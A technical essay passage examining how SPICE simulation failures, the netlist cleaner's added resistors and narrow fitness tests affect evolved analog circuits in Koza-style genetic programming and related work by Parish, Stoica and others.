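The amplifier from generation 120 also contained five ideal current sources, which supplied 1.37 milliamperes, 951 microamperes, 60.9 microamperes, 49.7 microamperes and 13.7 picoamperes. The largest is 100 million times the smallest. The LM124 diagram on Koza and colleagues' slides has four sources between 4 and 100 microamperes, a range of 25 to 1.

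The four larger currents are ordinary. An engineer could produce each one with a current mirror and a resistor of about 21 to 590 kilo-ohms between the supplies. Producing 13.7 picoamperes the same way would require a resistor of about 2 teraohms. Leakage in an ordinary small transistor, or across a slightly dirty circuit board, can easily exceed that current. To help the calculation, SPICE by default places a conductance of $10^{-12}$ siemens across each transistor junction, and 15 volts across that conductance produce a similar current of 15 picoamperes.

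The smallest current source therefore probably has no effect at most points in a circuit. It could matter at a node connected only through very large resistances, and the amplifier contained several 1-gigaohm resistors. Through one of them, 13.7 picoamperes would produce 13.7 millivolts, which a gain of 100 would amplify to 1.37 volts. Deleting the source and repeating the five tests would show whether it matters.

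The larger sources need a different check because the simulated versions are ideal. A current mirror needs at least a few tenths of a volt across it. If the voltage reverses, the mirror stops working, but an ideal source keeps delivering its current and feeds power into the circuit. If the source connects two internal points, that power comes from neither supply, and a measurement of supply current can miss it.

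Two of these sources affected the score. The 1.37-milliampere source brought the amplifier's behavior under different loads within its limits, and the 951-microampere source did the same for input bias current. Replacing both with transistor mirrors and resimulating the amplifier would show whether it still met those two requirements. The mirrors' reference currents would add to the supply current, which was already too high.

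## Netlists that SPICE cannot solve or solves unreliably

SPICE has to find an operating point before it can run any other analysis. If it fails, even a simple filter gets no frequency response and therefore no score. Randomly generated circuits often fail at this step because their equations have no unique solution or because SPICE does not find the one that exists. Less often, SPICE returns a wrong answer or an operating point that a real circuit would not stay at.

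### How SPICE finds an operating point

*Behavioural Synthesis of Analogue Integrated Circuits* (Parish, 2010) describes SPICE as little more than a solver of simultaneous equations. Each node except ground contributes one equation, from Kirchhoff's current law. Each voltage source or inductor adds an unknown current and one more equation. If every component is linear, SPICE solves the equations in one pass by elimination.

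Transistors and diodes are not linear, so SPICE uses Newton's method. It guesses the voltages, replaces each nonlinear device with the straight line that touches its curve at the guess, and solves the resulting linear circuit. The solution becomes the next guess. For a single node, the rule is

$$V_{n+1}=V_n-\frac{f(V_n)}{f'(V_n)}$$

where $f$ is the sum of the currents leaving the node and $f'$ is its slope.

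Take a diode fed from 5 volts through a 1-kilo-ohm resistor. A diode is a single junction like the one between a transistor's base and emitter, and its current is also exponential. If its saturation current is $10^{-14}$ amperes, the node equation is

$$f(V)=\frac{V-5}{1000}+10^{-14}\left(e^{V/V_T}-1\right)=0$$

From a first guess of 750 millivolts, Newton's method proceeds as follows.

| Guess | Voltage | Current through resistor | Current through diode |
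|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750.0 mV | 4.25 mA | 39.9 mA |
| 2 | 726.9 mV | 4.27 mA | 16.3 mA |
| 3 | 707.9 mV | 4.29 mA | 7.81 mA |
| 4 | 696.3 mV | 4.30 mA | 4.99 mA |
| 5 | 692.8 mV | 4.31 mA | 4.35 mA |
| 6 | 692.5 mV | 4.31 mA | 4.31 mA |

The last two guesses differ by about 0.3 millivolts, which is within the default tolerance of 0.1%, so the iteration stops.

A poor first guess makes the same problem much harder. According to Parish, SPICE starts every node at zero volts unless it is connected directly to a source. At zero volts the diode barely conducts, so the first straight line puts the next guess at 5 volts. At 5 volts the exponential gives a current of about $10^{70}$ amperes, and its slope is so steep that each step lowers the voltage by only 26 millivolts. The method would need about 170 iterations, but ngspice stops after 100 by default. SPICE programs avoid this failure by limiting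 how far the voltage across a junction can move in one iteration. The limit works well for one diode but is less dependable in a network of 25 transistors, where each voltage affects many others.

### Netlists without a unique solution

Some netlists defeat the solver whatever the first guess, because their steady-state equations are degenerate.

| Part of the netlist | Steady-state equations | Solutions |
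|---|---|---|
| Two capacitors in series, with nothing else at the middle node | No current reaches the node at any voltage | Any voltage |
| Two ideal inductors in parallel | Both inductors are plain wires | Any current around the loop |
| An ideal inductor across a 2-volt source | The same two nodes must be both 2 volts and 0 volts apart | None |
| Resistors connected only to each other | Only the differences between their voltages are fixed | Any common voltage |
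| A current source feeding only a capacitor | The current has nowhere to go | None |

In each case, elimination ends in a division by zero, which SPICE reports as a singular matrix. The linear method used in AC analysis produces an answer only when the equations have a unique solution, although Parish writes that it always does. The equations for an isolated group of resistors have no unique solution at any frequency.

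Koza's circuit-constructing functions easily produce such netlists. If the modifiable wire that SERIES leaves between two capacitors stays a wire, the node between them has no DC path to ground. PARALLEL0 can produce a loop of two inductors in the same way.

Both of these circuits are sound. Two 10-nanofarad capacitors in series behave like one 5-nanofarad capacitor at any frequency above zero, and engineers connect capacitors this way. In a real circuit, leakage through the capacitors determines the voltage of the middle node, and winding resistance determines how two parallel inductors share a current. An ideal netlist omits both, so SPICE has too few equations. LTspice avoids the inductor problem by giving each inductor a default series resistance of 1 milliohm.

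### When the iteration does not settle

Newton's method can fail to find a valid solution to a strongly nonlinear circuit. In a differential pair, for example, the two output currents differ by an amount proportional to $\tanh(V/2V_T)$, where $V$ is the difference between the input voltages. If feedback requires the currents to be equal, the solution is $V=0$. From a guess of 50 millivolts, the unmodified method moves to −38, then 15, then −0.8 millivolts, and nearly reaches zero on the next step. From 62 millivolts it diverges, moving to −79 millivolts, then 196 millivolts, then about −25 volts.

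The difference arises because the curve flattens once nearly all the current flows through one transistor. The tangent to a nearly flat curve crosses zero far from the point where it touches the curve. High-gain amplifiers have steep curves with flat ends, so a search for gain tends to produce circuits on which the method works poorly.

Another cause, according to Parish, is that some transistor models have small jumps where one formula takes over from another. The solver can move back and forth across a jump until it reaches the iteration limit.

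SPICE has several aids for such cases. One is GMIN, a tiny conductance across every junction that keeps the slope of the junction's current-voltage curve from falling to exactly zero when a transistor is off. Many versions can also start with a much larger conductance, which makes the circuit nearly linear. They then reduce it in stages, using each solution as the first guess for the next stage.

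Source stepping works similarly. With every source set to zero, all the voltages are zero, which gives SPICE a known solution to start from. It then raises the sources gradually and solves the circuit at each step.

An engineer can also choose first guesses and tolerances to suit the circuit, but an automated search can't do so for thousands of unfamiliar topologies. Parish judged that higher iteration limits and source stepping were suitable for every candidate, although source stepping takes considerable time. The best GMIN value and starting voltages depend on the individual circuit.

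### Operating points that a real circuit would not hold

A nonlinear circuit can have several operating points, and SPICE reports whichever one it converges to. The standard example is a pair of inverters that each drive the other's input. With a 5-volt supply, one output can be high and the other low, or the reverse. In a third solution, both outputs are at about 2.5 volts.

When two identical inverters are connected in a loop and both sides start from the same guess, Newton's method tends to converge to the symmetrical solution, in which both outputs have the same voltage. A real circuit does not stay in that state, because the loop amplifies any small disturbance. If each inverter has a gain of 20 at that point, a disturbance of 1 microvolt returns around the loop as 400 microvolts and keeps growing until one output is high and the other is low.

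AC analysis can then assign a high gain to a circuit that would not amplify at all. With positive feedback, the computed gain is

$$|G|=\frac{A}{|1-T|}$$

where $A$ is the gain without feedback and $T$ is the fraction of a disturbance that returns after one trip around the loop. If $A$ is 100 and $T$ is 1.01, the formula gives 10,000, an apparent improvement of 40 decibels. With $T$ above 1, however, a steady disturbance grows on each trip, and the real output drifts to one of its limits. A circuit with $T$ at 0.99 has the same computed gain and is stable, so a score based only on the size of the output cannot tell the two apart.

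Other circuits have a good operating point that they may never reach. In some current references, each half sets the current in the other half. Zero current in both halves is also a solution, and the circuit can stay in that state when it is switched on. Engineers add a small start-up circuit to prevent this. SPICE may go straight to the working solution, and then an evolved reference is not penalized for lacking a start-up circuit. A transient analysis that ramps the supplies up from zero would reveal the problem, as long as the simulated transistors are not perfectly matched.

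### The penalty and the netlist cleaner

Koza's system gave any circuit that SPICE could not simulate a penalty fitness of 100 million. Lower fitness was better, so these circuits ranked far below even a lowpass filter with no output, which scored 610. Most circuits in the first generation received the penalty.

The penalty keeps the search running without human help, but it is the same for every failure. A nearly finished filter with one floating node scores the same as a random circuit that SPICE cannot solve, so selection cannot favor the filter. Selection also favors circuits that SPICE can solve easily before it favors circuits that perform well.

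To reduce failures, before simulating each netlist, Koza's system removed dangling parts, which are attached at only one end, and tied floating nodes to ground through 1-gigaohm resistors, which supplied the missing equations. Ngspice has a similar option, RSHUNT, which connects every node to ground through a resistor whose value the user sets.

Removing a dangling part is harmless in the simulation, since no current can flow through it. The added resistor, however, is a new component that the evolved program did not specify. Koza's group held that it had no significant electrical effect.

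### What 1 gigaohm does to a circuit

The claim holds for the case the resistor was meant to solve. A 1-gigaohm resistor at the node between two 10-nanofarad capacitors in series has a noticeable effect only below about 0.008 hertz. At 1 hertz, the lowest frequency scored for the lowpass filter, it changes the node's voltage by about 0.003%. The claim also holds for an isolated group of resistors, because the single connection to ground fixes the group's voltage without carrying any current.

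Very small capacitors are an exception. Koza's ten decades of component values could extend down to around 10 femtofarads, depending on the central value. At a node between two capacitors of that size, the resistor dominates below about 8,000 hertz. At 100 hertz, it reduces the node's voltage to about an eightieth of what it would be with the capacitors alone. This hardly matters if the capacitors feed a 1-kilohm load, since almost no signal gets through them anyway, but it could matter at the input of a sensitive amplifier.

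The claim is false for any node that must carry a steady current. The 2004 amplifier project allowed an input bias current of up to 80 nanoamperes. Through a 1-gigaohm resistor, that current would drop 80 volts, more than five times the 15-volt supply. The voltage cannot move that far, so the transistor would receive much less current than it needs and would nearly switch off.

The resistor can also switch on a transistor that should be off. Suppose the emitter of a PNP transistor is at +15 volts and its base is connected only to a capacitor. If the cleaner counts the base as a floating node and ties it to ground through the resistor, about 14 nanoamperes flow out of the base. With a current gain of 100, the collector delivers 1.4 microamperes, which produces 1.4 volts across a 1-megaohm resistor. A second transistor with the same gain could amplify that current to 140 microamperes. If the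 builder follows the evolved design and leaves out the cleaner's resistor, only leakage current reaches the base, and the stage may not work.

In that case, the score would depend on a part that exists only in the simulation. A builder could add a real 1-gigaohm resistor, though leakage across the circuit board makes resistances that large unreliable.

The schematic of the 2004 amplifier from generation 120 shows five 1-gigaohm resistors. Koza and colleagues do not say whether evolution produced them or the system inserted them, but the labels and values suggest that the system inserted them. The three named resistors have uneven values (R1 is 521 ohms, R2 is 1.77 megaohms and R3 is 3.27 megaohms). The five 1-gigaohm resistors have no names, and their round value is about 300 times that of the largest named one. However, a 1-kilo-ohm resistor also lacks a name, so an unnamed part could come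 from a test fixture rather than the netlist cleaner.

With 15 volts across it, each of these resistors carries 15 nanoamperes, nearly a fifth of the amplifier's allowed bias current. This current may affect the amplifier's performance, depending on where the resistors are connected. Repeating the tests with all five changed to 100 gigaohms would show whether the amplifier depends on them, because its score would stay the same if it did not.

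### How many circuits could not be simulated

Parish built a system similar to Koza's, with program trees and an embryo, and recorded the failures in each generation. The system used HSPICE, a commercial version of SPICE, and most populations had 500 circuits. It gave a very poor score to any circuit that HSPICE could not simulate and abandoned any simulation that took longer than 60 seconds.

The number of failures was highest in the first generations and then fell, but it never reached zero. When the fitness measure compared the circuit's frequency response with a target curve, about 5% of circuits typically still failed. The rate was 10 to 20% in most experiments where the measure instead used the circuit's poles and zeros, numbers that determine the shape of its frequency response and that HSPICE calculates in a separate analysis.

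Newton's method cannot explain most of the higher rate. Those experiments evolved filters from linear components (resistors, capacitors and inductors), so SPICE did not need to iterate to find the operating point. Degenerate netlists and the pole-zero calculation are more likely causes. Parish also suggests that predation, which replaced poor circuits with new random ones, kept the rate up. At the usual setting of 5%, these replacements could directly account for at most 5 percentage points. The system saved the netlist and error messages of every failed circuit, which would have shown how common each kind of failure was, but Parish did not publish an analysis of them.

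The failures also took up a disproportionate share of the computing time, because SPICE tries several fallback methods before it stops. In the simplest experiment, a generation took roughly two to five minutes, so two or three circuits that ran into the 60-second limit lengthened it noticeably.

Parish had argued beforehand that simulators and genetic algorithms were inherently incompatible, because a simulator needs an engineer who knows roughly what result to expect, whereas a search has to accept every result. In the experiments, however, enough circuits were solvable for the search to find workable topologies, although the penalty for failed simulations wasted time and closed off parts of the search space.

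A different approach is to prevent degenerate netlists from arising. *A Robust Evolvable System for the Synthesis of Analog Circuits* (Torres Soto, Ponce de León Sentí and colleagues, 2010) represents a circuit as a linked list with one gene per component. Each gene holds the component's type, value and two nodes. A generator builds the list by connecting the current node to ground, the output node, an existing node or a new node. Crossover preserves these connections and avoids open and short circuits, and mutation replaces a component but keeps its two nodes.

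They tested the system on a version of Koza's lowpass problem with a looser stopband limit of 10 millivolts. Each of the 162 runs evaluated 600 circuits, 20 in each of 30 generations. They report that, on average, fewer than 1% of the circuits in a run could not be simulated.

Their table of results seems to contradict this. It gives an average of 5.97% for all the runs, 4.00% for the settings with the best fitness and 0.17% for the fastest settings. The average is probably a count with a misplaced percent sign, since 5.97 out of 600 circuits is just under 1%. The 0.17% would then be a true percentage, equal to one circuit in 600.

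Even if the rate is correct, the circuits were an easy test. They averaged five components and contained no transistors, so they did not test Newton's method. They were also poor filters. The best fitness in the table corresponds to a weighted error of about 309, while a plain wire scored 350 under Koza's similar formula. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different source voltages, but Torres Soto and colleagues acknowledge the low fitness values and attribute them to the small number of evaluations. The connection rules do not appear to forbid two capacitors in series, so the rate might rise in larger circuits.

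Netlists written by a language model fail for different reasons. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), a model wrote 150 SPICE netlists directly, and only 71 of them ran. Of the 79 failures, 31 were clearly due to malformed syntax and only four to convergence or a singular matrix. Many netlists referred to a subcircuit, such as an operational amplifier, without defining it. Koza's system largely avoids such mistakes because it generates the netlist text mechanically from a finished circuit, so its failures come mainly from the circuits themselves.

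### Errors that evolution could exploit

A failed simulation produces a penalty, whereas a wrong answer can produce a good score. Parish warns that transient analysis in particular can go wrong without any message from SPICE. By default, the program uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages the rates of change at the start and end of each time step. If a voltage should die away with time constant $\tau$ and the step is $h$, each step multiplies it by

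$$\frac{1-h/2\tau}{1+h/2\tau}$$

With a step of 20 time constants, the factor is −0.82. The true voltage would be practically zero after one step, but the computed voltage changes sign at every step and is still 13% of its original size after ten, which looks like an oscillation on a plot. SPICE adjusts its step size to limit such errors, though Parish notes that its error estimates can be far off. A search for oscillators could reward this false ringing. Koza's group scored the 1997 lowpass filter with AC analysis and the amplifier with a DC sweep, so this error could not have helped either circuit.

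Even rare numerical errors matter in a search this large. If SPICE gave an undeservedly excellent score to one circuit in ten million, an engineer would probably never see one. A typical 1997 run, with 38.6 million evaluations, would include about four. SPICE gives the same netlist the same score each time, so selection would preserve the error, and the error would spread if it survived small changes to the circuit.

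That shows only that exploitation is possible. Clear documented cases are hard to find, and neither Parish nor Torres Soto and colleagues report one. The 1997 amplifier with the implausible 650-volt output would be one if its printed sweep range were correct, but the range is at least as likely to be a misprint.

Parish reports an apparent simulation error in an evolved fourth-order Chebyshev lowpass filter. Its AC response showed a gain above 0 decibels at some frequencies, which Parish called a simulation error because the circuit was passive, with no transistors. Parish noted that higher accuracy settings did not remove the error. It did not help the search, because the filter had evolved under the pole-zero measure and Parish ran the AC analysis only afterwards.

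The result may have been correct, because a passive circuit can increase a signal's voltage, though not its power. Between a source resistance of 100 ohms and a load of 1 kilo-ohm, an ideal network of coils and capacitors can raise the output to 1.58 times the source voltage, a gain of 4 decibels. Parish's embryo had no fixed source resistor to prevent this, and a correct result would also have persisted at higher accuracy settings.

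HSPICE's pole-zero analysis was more clearly at fault. It often returned entirely inaccurate results for reasonably complex circuits, such as those containing operational amplifiers. Parish therefore scored the active filters on their frequency response, so the search could not exploit those errors.

The lack of clear cases is weak evidence that they are rare. For a case to be known, someone has to simulate the winning circuit again with tighter tolerances, a different integration method or a second program, and publish the result even if the circuit fails.

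## Circuits that pass the tested analysis and fail others

Each SPICE analysis covers only part of a circuit's behavior, so SPICE can solve the circuit's equations correctly and still miss its worst fault. If the search scores circuits on only one analysis, selection has no direct effect on behavior outside that analysis.

### What each analysis leaves out

| Analysis | What it leaves out | Example of a fault it misses |
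|---|---|---|
| Operating point | Every input voltage but one, and time | The output rests at the right voltage but never moves |
| DC sweep | Time, and inputs between the steps | The output takes hours to settle |
| AC small-signal analysis | Signal size and supply limits | The signal is too large for the supply |
| Transient analysis | Other inputs, and anything after the run ends | The output decays a second later |

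A circuit can pass a DC sweep even if it responds extremely slowly. Suppose a 100-megohm resistor feeds a 100-microfarad capacitor, the largest values in the ten-decade ranges given earlier, and the output is the capacitor's voltage. The computed output equals the input at every step, but the built circuit would have a time constant of 10,000 seconds, so its output would take almost three hours to complete 63% of its response to a step change in the input.

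The direction of the sweep can also matter. SPICE normally starts solving each point from the previous point's solution. If a circuit has two stable states over some range of inputs, an upward sweep tends to follow one state and a downward sweep the other. A single upward sweep then gives a clean curve with no sign of the second curve.

AC analysis has the opposite gap, since it accounts for frequency but not signal size. An amplifier with a gain of 60 decibels multiplies its input by 1,000. If the netlist specifies an AC input of 1 volt, SPICE calculates an output of 1,000 volts, whether the supplies are 15 volts or 5. The supplies affect the calculation only through the operating point, which determines the gain. With 15-volt supplies, the real output flattens once the input exceeds about 15 millivolts, and a 1-volt sine wave comes out as nearly a square wave.

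Engineers often enter 1 volt on purpose, because the output then equals the gain. The output is misleading only when a fitness measure treats it as a voltage that the circuit can deliver.

AC analysis also leaves out limits on how fast a large signal can change. If a stage has 10 microamperes available to charge 100 picofarads, its output can change by at most 0.1 volts per microsecond. A 10-kilohertz sine wave with an amplitude of 10 volts needs more than six times that rate. The AC result may show full gain at 10 kilohertz, while the real output is a much smaller triangular wave.

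Transient analysis accounts for time and supply limits if the component models do, but each run gives the response to only one input waveform, from one starting state, for a fixed duration. Testing a filter at 101 frequencies would require a separate run for each, or one long and complicated waveform. For a filter made only of ideal coils and capacitors, AC analysis is better because the circuit is linear, so the signal's size doesn't affect its shape.

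### The cube root circuit between its test points

Koza's group scored the 1997 cube root circuit with a DC sweep at 21 input voltages from −250 to +250 millivolts. The points are 25 millivolts apart, but the cube root rises by very different amounts between them.

| Input step | Rise in the correct output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 mV | 292 mV |
| 25 to 50 mV | 76 mV |
| 50 to 75 mV | 53 mV |
| 100 to 125 mV | 36 mV |
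| 225 to 250 mV | 22 mV |

The correct output at 250 millivolts is 630 millivolts, so nearly half of the positive output range falls between zero and the next test point. The same is true on the negative side.

A circuit's output could match all 21 points exactly and follow straight lines between them. Its error score would be zero, even though its output at an input of 4.8 millivolts would be 56 millivolts instead of 169.

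No circuit can follow a cube root curve to zero, where the curve is vertical and would require infinite gain. The higher a circuit's gain for small inputs, the closer to zero it can follow the curve. A circuit with a gain of 1,000 near zero could follow it down to an input of about 32 microvolts. The straight-line circuit has a gain of 11.7 near zero, and the sweep cannot distinguish it from the circuit with a gain of 1,000.

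The tests include an input of zero, but the simulated transistors match perfectly. If mismatched parts shifted the input by 1 millivolt, the output at zero would be off by 100 millivolts. The same shift at an input of 125 millivolts would change the correct output by only 1.3 millivolts. The steepest part of the curve is therefore the least tested, even though it is the most sensitive to mismatch in real components.

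Spacing the same 21 points evenly across the output range would have put the first four positive inputs at 0.25, 2, 6.75 and 16 millivolts, all inside the gap. None of this shows that the evolved circuit misbehaved near zero. A single transistor responds smoothly over 25 millivolts, with its current changing by a factor of about 2.6. But high-gain stages can switch within a fraction of a millivolt, and a circuit with 36 transistors could contain several of them.

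A search exploited such a gap in a purely mathematical problem. In *Iterative Refinement of Computational Circuits using Genetic Programming*, Streeter, Keane and Koza first evolved formulas for the sine function between 0 and π/2, scoring them at 100 evenly spaced points. Each new run evolved a formula to correct the error left by the previous ones. The first four corrections worked. The fifth also improved the score, but a symbolic mathematics program then revealed a large spike between two of the points and showed that the average error over the whole interval had become about 349 times worse.

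The formulas were ratios of polynomials, which spike where the denominator is close to zero. The points were about 0.016 apart, so a narrow spike could easily fit between them. SPICE did not cause these spikes, so better component models would not have helped.

### Ramps instead of sweeps

A few years after the first computational circuits, Mydlowec and Koza acknowledged in *Use of Time-Domain Simulations in Automatic Synthesis of Computational Circuits Using GP* (2000) that DC sweeps take much less computing time but do not necessarily lead to robust circuits that compute the right function over time. They replaced the sweep with several transient simulations per candidate, and evolved the topology and sizing of circuits for squaring, taking square roots and multiplying. They also evolved a lag circuit, which control engineers use to make an output follow its input gradually.

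The lag circuit shows why the change was necessary. In its simplest form, it is a resistor followed by a capacitor to ground. Once the circuit settles, its output equals its input, so a DC sweep can't distinguish it from a plain wire, and scoring it requires a simulation that includes time.

For the computational circuits, one transient run would not have been enough. Suppose the input rises steadily from 0 to 1 volt over one second. At every moment, the input in volts equals the elapsed time in seconds. An integrator, a circuit that accumulates its input over time, then produces

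$$2\int_0^t s\,ds=t^2$$

if it has a gain of 2 per second. Its output is exactly the square of the input, although it computes no squares. Hold the input at half a volt and its output keeps climbing.

Streeter and colleagues used two ramps that differ in direction and speed, so a circuit cannot do well on both by responding to elapsed time. One rose from 0 to 1 volt in one second, and the other fell from 1 to 0 volts in 100 seconds. On the falling ramp, the correct square drops from 1 volt to zero, while the integrator's output starts at zero and climbs until it reaches the supply voltage. The group compared the output with the target at 100 time steps per ramp and multiplied the error by ten wherever it was more than 1% of the desired value.

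The ramps are very slow, though, and even the faster one changes by only 1 volt per second. Streeter and colleagues give signal processing at extremely high frequencies as a use for computational circuits, and a 1-megahertz sine wave between 0 and 1 volt changes up to about three million times as fast. The new measure excluded circuits that work only at rest or only in one direction, but it did not test how fast the remaining circuits could operate. It may also test fewer input combinations for circuits with two inputs, such as multipliers, because a nested DC sweep can cover a grid of combinations while each transient run follows a single path through that grid.

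The most useful evidence on unseen inputs comes from Streeter and colleagues, who simulated a cubic signal generator from a patent issued in December 2000, then evolved a second circuit to approximate its error. Adding the two circuits' outputs cut the average error on the two ramps from 7.13 to 0.987 millivolts. The combination also outperformed the patented circuit on various inputs that the search had not used.

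A third circuit, evolved to correct the remaining error, improved the score again, to 0.924 millivolts. But the output had sharp spikes and was generally no better than the previous one on unseen inputs. The large first correction was real, but the last 6% seems to have come from fitting the two test waveforms.

The test fixture also left out conditions that a real circuit would face. In the runs that started without a patented circuit, the source resistance was one millionth of an ohm and the load was 1 gigaohm. Such a source loses only a microvolt when supplying an ampere, and such a load draws one nanoampere from a 1-volt output. A candidate could therefore take any amount of current from its input and needed to deliver almost none at its output. For the patented circuit, a voltage-adding block in the simulation combined the outputs. A real adder with a gain error of 0.1% would be off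 by 2 millivolts at the full output of 2 volts, twice the average error that the correction had achieved.

### Forsten's voltage reference

A property can also go untested when the right analysis runs under too few conditions. Forsten, whose evolved inverter drew too much current, used the same parts to evolve a voltage reference with at most eight components. Its output was supposed to stay at 2.5 volts while the supply varied from 4 to 10 volts. He included temperature in the test by running the DC sweep at 27 and 60°C.

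The tested analysis did not include current. The finished circuit had a 20-ohm resistor that drew a large current when the supply voltage was high. If that resistor connected the supply to the output, as is common, it would carry 375 milliamperes at a 10-volt supply and dissipate 2.8 watts.

Forsten replaced it with a 10 kilo-ohm resistor. The current dropped to 0.5 milliamperes with a 4-volt supply and 1.4 milliamperes with a 10-volt supply, but the output fell to about 1.3 volts. The circuit therefore relied on the wasted current to reach its target, and an engineer could not remove that current at the end of the design process.

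The modified circuit also worked properly only with a very light load. A 100-kilo-ohm load lowered the output from 1.3 volts to about 1.25, which suggests an internal resistance of roughly 4 kilo-ohms. With a 1-kilo-ohm load, that resistance would leave only about 0.26 volts, and Forsten found that the reference no longer worked properly at that load. The search is not necessarily responsible for all of this, because he tested the loads after changing the resistor. The original circuit may have driven a load much better, though it drew a large current.

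The altered reference drifted with temperature, even though the search had tested for this. With the new resistor and a 4-volt supply, the output fell from 1.29 volts at 27°C to 1.18 volts at 60°C, or about 0.26% per degree. A single base-emitter voltage drifts by about 0.3% per degree, so the altered reference was hardly steadier than one transistor junction. The search had balanced the circuit around a 20-ohm resistor, and a different value could easily spoil the cancellation of temperature effects.

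Every fault in this example shows up in an ordinary DC sweep. Forsten found the current by plotting it and the load problem by changing one resistance. Neither required a transient analysis or a more detailed transistor model.

### Logic gates at the wrong speed

Logic gates are clearer examples of circuits that fail over longer timescales. A group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory evolved them from individual transistors, using genetic algorithms rather than Koza's program trees. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues describe a NAND gate, whose output should be low only when both inputs are high. The gate worked when its inputs changed within microseconds, but its output was wrong when they simulated it over seconds.

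The group had evolved several such circuits, which worked only if the inputs switched before stored charge drained away. A small capacitance can hold a voltage for a while without any transistor maintaining it. If 1 picoampere leaks from a 1-picofarad capacitance, the voltage drops by 1 volt per second. At that rate, the loss over a 10-microsecond test is 10 microvolts, too little to affect any score, but a high output of 3.3 volts nearly disappears after three seconds.

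Conversely, gates that evolved under slow tests were slow, because nothing rewarded a quick response. Stoica and colleagues therefore recommend either testing at both speeds or making the transient run long enough to expose leakage while keeping its time steps short. In one later experiment, they extended the run to 1.5 seconds. The resulting gate, evolved for 1-kilohertz signals and a 40-picofarad load, also worked at 1 megahertz when they reduced the load to 1 picofarad.

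The order of the inputs can also hide a fault. An earlier run tested an OR gate, whose output should be high if at least one input is high, with the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order. The correct outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the output rises once and never has to fall. When Stoica and colleagues tested other orders, the output fell very slowly. Testing every input change that should flip the output takes seven steps instead of four, for example 00, 10, 00, 01, 00, 11 and 00.

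Another of their circuits, an AND gate, passed its test with a fixed capacitor as the load but gave degraded voltages when it drove a copy of itself. Its inputs were connected to the source and drain terminals of its transistors, which carry the main current, so the gate drew current from whatever came before it. This is a serious flaw because logic gates normally drive other gates.

Circuits evolved on physical hardware can have the same problem. In *Evolving circuits in seconds*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2002) tested about 100,000 candidates on a chip of reconfigurable transistors in tens to hundreds of seconds. The search produced unsatisfactory logic circuits when the fitness measure left out the time scale. Observing each candidate for even one second would have taken about 28 hours. Rapidly reusing the chip also caused transient and memory effects that made some solutions unstable,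 a fault that SPICE does not have.

Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel at Heidelberg University also tested circuits on a chip, and examined the effect of test order more systematically, in *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits*. They held one input at each of eight voltages and stepped the other upward through 64 voltages, measuring each of the 512 combinations in less than 15 microseconds. Many gates that did well on this upward sweep did poorly when the same kind of test ran downward, in random order or with the inputs exchanged.

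Langeheine and colleagues point out that a true DC measurement would require an infinite wait before each reading. In some runs, they randomized the order of the inputs so that candidates could not benefit from a regular sequence. A SPICE operating-point analysis solves for the settled state directly, so a gate cannot exploit input order there as it could in a quick hardware test. However, a gate that settles far too slowly passes in SPICE and fails on the chip.

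### When untested properties come along anyway

Some circuits work well outside their tests. Koza's group scored the 96-decibel amplifier only on a DC sweep, but it also had a gain of 94.1 decibels in a transient analysis at 1 kilohertz. That is a factor of about 50,700, which is 22% lower than the 64,860 measured in the sweep.

If a single time constant causes this loss, the gain falls by 3 decibels at about 1,250 hertz. That is fast for an amplifier with so much gain and so little feedback. Commercial operational amplifiers often start to lose gain at around 10 hertz because their designers slow them down to prevent oscillation under feedback. The evolved amplifier's speed is therefore no evidence that it would be stable with feedback.

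Part of the result follows from physics. If a circuit's operating points are stable, its response to a sufficiently slow signal must follow the DC curve, because the transistors that provide the DC gain also provide the gain at low frequencies. This doesn't settle how slow the signal must be, which depends on the circuit's capacitances.

The sweep neither rewarded nor penalized those capacitances. A 1-microfarad capacitor at a point with a resistance of 100 kilo-ohms would have reduced the gain at 1 kilohertz by a factor of more than 600 without changing the DC score. The circuits were fast because small transistors like the 2N3904 are fast unless something slows them down, and adding such a capacitor would not have improved the score.

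Supply current is different because using more of it can help a search for gain. Forsten's 20-ohm resistor helped produce the target voltage, so selection kept it. The NAND gate that relied on stored charge is probably a similar case. A circuit that drives its output for some inputs and keeps the old voltage for the others can work with fewer correct connections, so it is easier to find.

Whether an evolved circuit works outside its tested conditions also depends on how far the new conditions are from the tested ones. Stoica and colleagues report that most, but not all, of their solutions tolerated supply changes of 10% and temperatures from −20 to 200°C without having evolved under them. They also warn that evolved designs do not normally work outside the tight conditions of the search. These two statements are easier to reconcile given the sizes of the changes. A logic gate has some margin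 between its high and low voltages, and a 10% shift in the supply may use up only part of it, whereas going from microseconds to seconds makes the test a million times longer.

A search that uses a poor test can still find a good circuit. Some of the gates that Langeheine and colleagues evolved with the simple upward sweep passed all of their later checks, including tests on a second chip. A gate that responds only to its present inputs passes in any input order, so the search can find one with the upward sweep, even though that test scores it no higher than a gate that passes only in the tested order.

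Restricting the permitted circuits can also give them a property without a test for it. Stoica and colleagues allowed inputs to connect only to the control terminals of the transistors, which draw almost no steady current. Candidate circuits then put little load on whatever drove them, and the search for gates that could drive one another was almost ten times faster.

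## Building physical limits into the search

A search can enforce a physical limit through the score or through the rules for constructing circuits. Enforcing it through the score often requires extra simulation of every candidate. A construction rule takes almost no computing time, but it excludes some sound designs along with the bad ones. Koza's group tried both in the 2004 amplifier project.

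### Culling rules and narrower ranges

Koza and colleagues severely penalized any circuit that lacked a connection to an input, an output or a power supply it needed. This rule mostly saves computing time, since a circuit with no path from input to output cannot amplify. It also keeps selection from favoring disconnected circuits, which can earn partial credit because an output wired to ground has no offset and a circuit without a supply draws no supply current. However, a 1-gigaohm resistor to the supply counts as a connection even though it delivers almost no current.

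The group also culled circuits that drew excessive current from the positive or negative supply. This check needs no extra simulation, but how well it protects transistors depends on the threshold. With supplies of +15 and −15 volts, a limit of 20 milliamperes caps the power from the supplies at 600 milliwatts. Fairchild allows 625 milliwatts for a single 2N3904, so the supplies could not overheat any transistor of that type. The group's threshold must have been higher, since an amplifier that drew 30 milliamperes passed. A strict limit would rule out circuits that have to deliver power, such as a loudspeaker amplifier. No limit on supply current would exclude a circuit like Forsten's inverter, which overloaded a transistor through its input.

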